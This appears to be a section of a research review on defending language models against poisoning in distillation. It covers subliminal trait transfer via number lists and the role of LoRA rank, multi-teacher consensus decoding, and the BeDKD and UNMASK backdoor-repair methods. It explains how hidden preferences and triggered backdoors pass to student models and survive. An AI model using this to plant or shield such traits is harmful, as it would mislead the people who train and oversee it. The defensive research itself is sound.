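Choosing safe-looking prompts and answers may not be enough, because a teacher can pass on a trait through unrelated text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up, in which a teacher is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. The experimenters discard any output that contains anything but numbers. A student trained on the rest becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

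Sumit and colleagues note that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model, so a defender can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher from a different family. Nief and colleagues found two further conditions in experiments on open models.

The first concerns LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing a model's weights and training a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how complex it can be. When the teacher favoured wolves, the student mentioned a wolf in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. The rank at which the teacher's preference transferred most strongly varied by animal, and the transfer disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

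The student also has to receive similar surrounding text in training and in use. For most chat models, this text begins with a standing instruction, such as one that gives the model's name. The rank-32 student reached 50.4% with the same instruction in both stages, but only 12.9% without it in use. The instruction acts rather like an accidental trigger. When Nief and colleagues applied the learned correction only at the word "Qwen", the model's name, they recovered most of the effect.

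These conditions make subliminal learning look fragile, but they may not cover every case. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether LoRA explains those results.

Nief and colleagues also varied the teacher's sampling temperature, which makes its text more random as it rises. A preference for cats passed on best with no randomness, but a preference for eagles passed on best at higher temperatures. They suggest that randomness can expose a preference that the teacher's most likely token would hide. Noisier labels could therefore strengthen the trait as well as weaken it.

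### Agreement among several teachers

PATE protects an image classifier by making many teachers vote on each label. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, apply a similar idea to every token of a text, without PATE's privacy noise. The defender needs datasets for the same task from several suppliers:

1. Fine-tune one teacher on each supplier's data, starting from the same base model.
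2. Write new answers to all the prompts, using only token probabilities that the teachers support jointly.
3. Train a fresh copy of the base model on the new answers.

The simplest rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a poisoned teacher gives a dangerous word 70%, a safe word 20% and everything else 10%, while a clean teacher gives them 5%, 80% and 15%. The minimum rule gives the dangerous word 14%, whereas averaging would give it 37.5%. Narang and colleagues prove that when only one teacher raises a token's probability, averaging always preserves part of the increase.

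A stricter version compares each teacher with the base model. It changes a token's probability only if all the teachers moved it in the same direction, and then only by the smallest of their changes. Otherwise it keeps the base model's probability, so it is only as safe as the base model.

In one experiment, five of six teachers learned from harmful medical advice and the sixth from sound advice. All six also learned to end their answers with a joke, which stood in for a useful skill. The next table shows the results on 320 medical answers.

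| Method | Harmful advice | Ends with a joke |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.9% | 0% |
| One model trained on all the data | 8.8% | 87.5% |
| Average of the teachers' weight changes | 13.4% | 83.8% |
| Minimum rule | 6.9% | 80.3% |
| Comparison with the base model | 1.6% | 78.4% |
| Student of the comparison rule | 3.8% | 63.4% |

One sound teacher was enough to block most of the harmful advice, but the student lost some of the protection and some of the useful skill. Students did better in a second experiment, in which four teachers also learned to identify what a user wants from a voice assistant. When three of the four teachers were trained on harmful advice, the student gave such advice in 2.5% of answers and identified the user's intent 86.7% of the time, up from 65.8% for the base model.

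The method also defended against subliminal learning. Two teachers learned hidden preferences for pandas and eagles from number lists. The student's preference for these animals exceeded the base model's by only 0.55 percentage points in total, and the student kept the joke in 86% of its answers.

Requiring all the teachers to agree can discard useful skills. When one of four teachers had not learned the joke, the minimum rule never produced it. Requiring support from any three teachers restored it in 81% of answers. But in the medical experiment, harmful advice under the same relaxed rule rose from 1% to 45% of answers as the number of harmful teachers increased from one to three. A defender therefore has to estimate how many suppliers might share the same fault, and one attacker posing as several suppliers could defeat the rule.

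Narang and colleagues did not test a triggered backdoor, so they report no attack success rate. Their method should help if some prompts contain the trigger and only one teacher responds to it, because the other teachers would block the attacker's words. If the trigger is rare and no prompt contains it, a fresh student should be safe even without the method.

### Repairing a poisoned language model

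Two other methods use distillation to repair a model that already has a backdoor. In *BeDKD*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) use BERT, a language model, to classify short texts. They fine-tune a copy of the poisoned model on a few clean examples with deliberately wrong labels, so that the copy forgets the ordinary task but keeps the backdoor. Training examples on which the copy still agrees with the original are probably poisoned. They then train a student model to match the poisoned model on clean examples and disagree with it on the suspicious ones.

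Across six attacks on film reviews, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95.95% to 1.79%, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 90%. Ordinary distillation left the ASR at 92.91%. The student started as a copy of the poisoned model, so training it to imitate that model did little to remove the backdoor.

BeDKD uses wrong labels only to find poisoned examples, as the BaDExpert method does for images. Wrong labels alone also damaged the backdoor in the copy, which then missed about 62% of the poisoned texts. A penalty that kept the copy's outputs and internal features close to the original model's reduced the share missed to about 21%.

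*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, a method for repairing backdoored models that fill in many masked tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. UNMASK first locates the trigger by looking for a word that strongly affects the answer but fits poorly with the rest of the prompt. A frozen copy of the model then acts as the teacher and receives a clean prompt. The student receives the same prompt with and without the trigger, and learns to give the teacher's answer both times.

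With 512 unlabelled prompts, this cut the average ASR from 95% to 1%. The average quality of ordinary answers hardly changed, going from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5. UNMASK deliberately shows the student the trigger with a harmless label, which replaces the attacker's link. The defender must first find the trigger, which requires coming across at least one prompt that contains it.

### Randomised labels for text

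Nobody appears to have published a test of label DP or randomised response against a backdoor in a language model. Razmi and colleagues tested label DP only on images. Research on private preference labels has applied randomised response to language models, but its experiments with corrupted labels used no trigger. The nearest evidence comes from Fu and colleagues' swapped signals and the wrong labels in BeDKD. Wu and colleagues also describe a 2024 method that fine-tunes a poisoned language model on randomly flipped labels, again to detect poisoned examples.

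The size of the vocabulary helps to explain the gap. The small Gemma model that Sumit and colleagues used has 262,144 tokens. If each token counts as a label, randomised response with ε = 1 would keep only about one label in 96,000. Keeping half of them would require an ε of about 12.5, which offers almost no privacy. Restricting the choice to the ten most likely tokens would help, but randomised response with ε = 1 would still replace more than three-quarters of the tokens. Protecting a whole answer of 100 tokens, rather than a single token, would weaken the guarantee from ε to 100ε.

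Randomised response is more practical when a text has a single label, such as a film review marked positive or negative. Fu and colleagues' sentiment backdoor would suit a first test, since the defender could randomise the teacher's label for each review and measure the attack success rate at several values of ε. At ε = 1, about 73% of triggered reviews would keep the attacker's label, so the noise would have to work by making the student learn the trigger more slowly.
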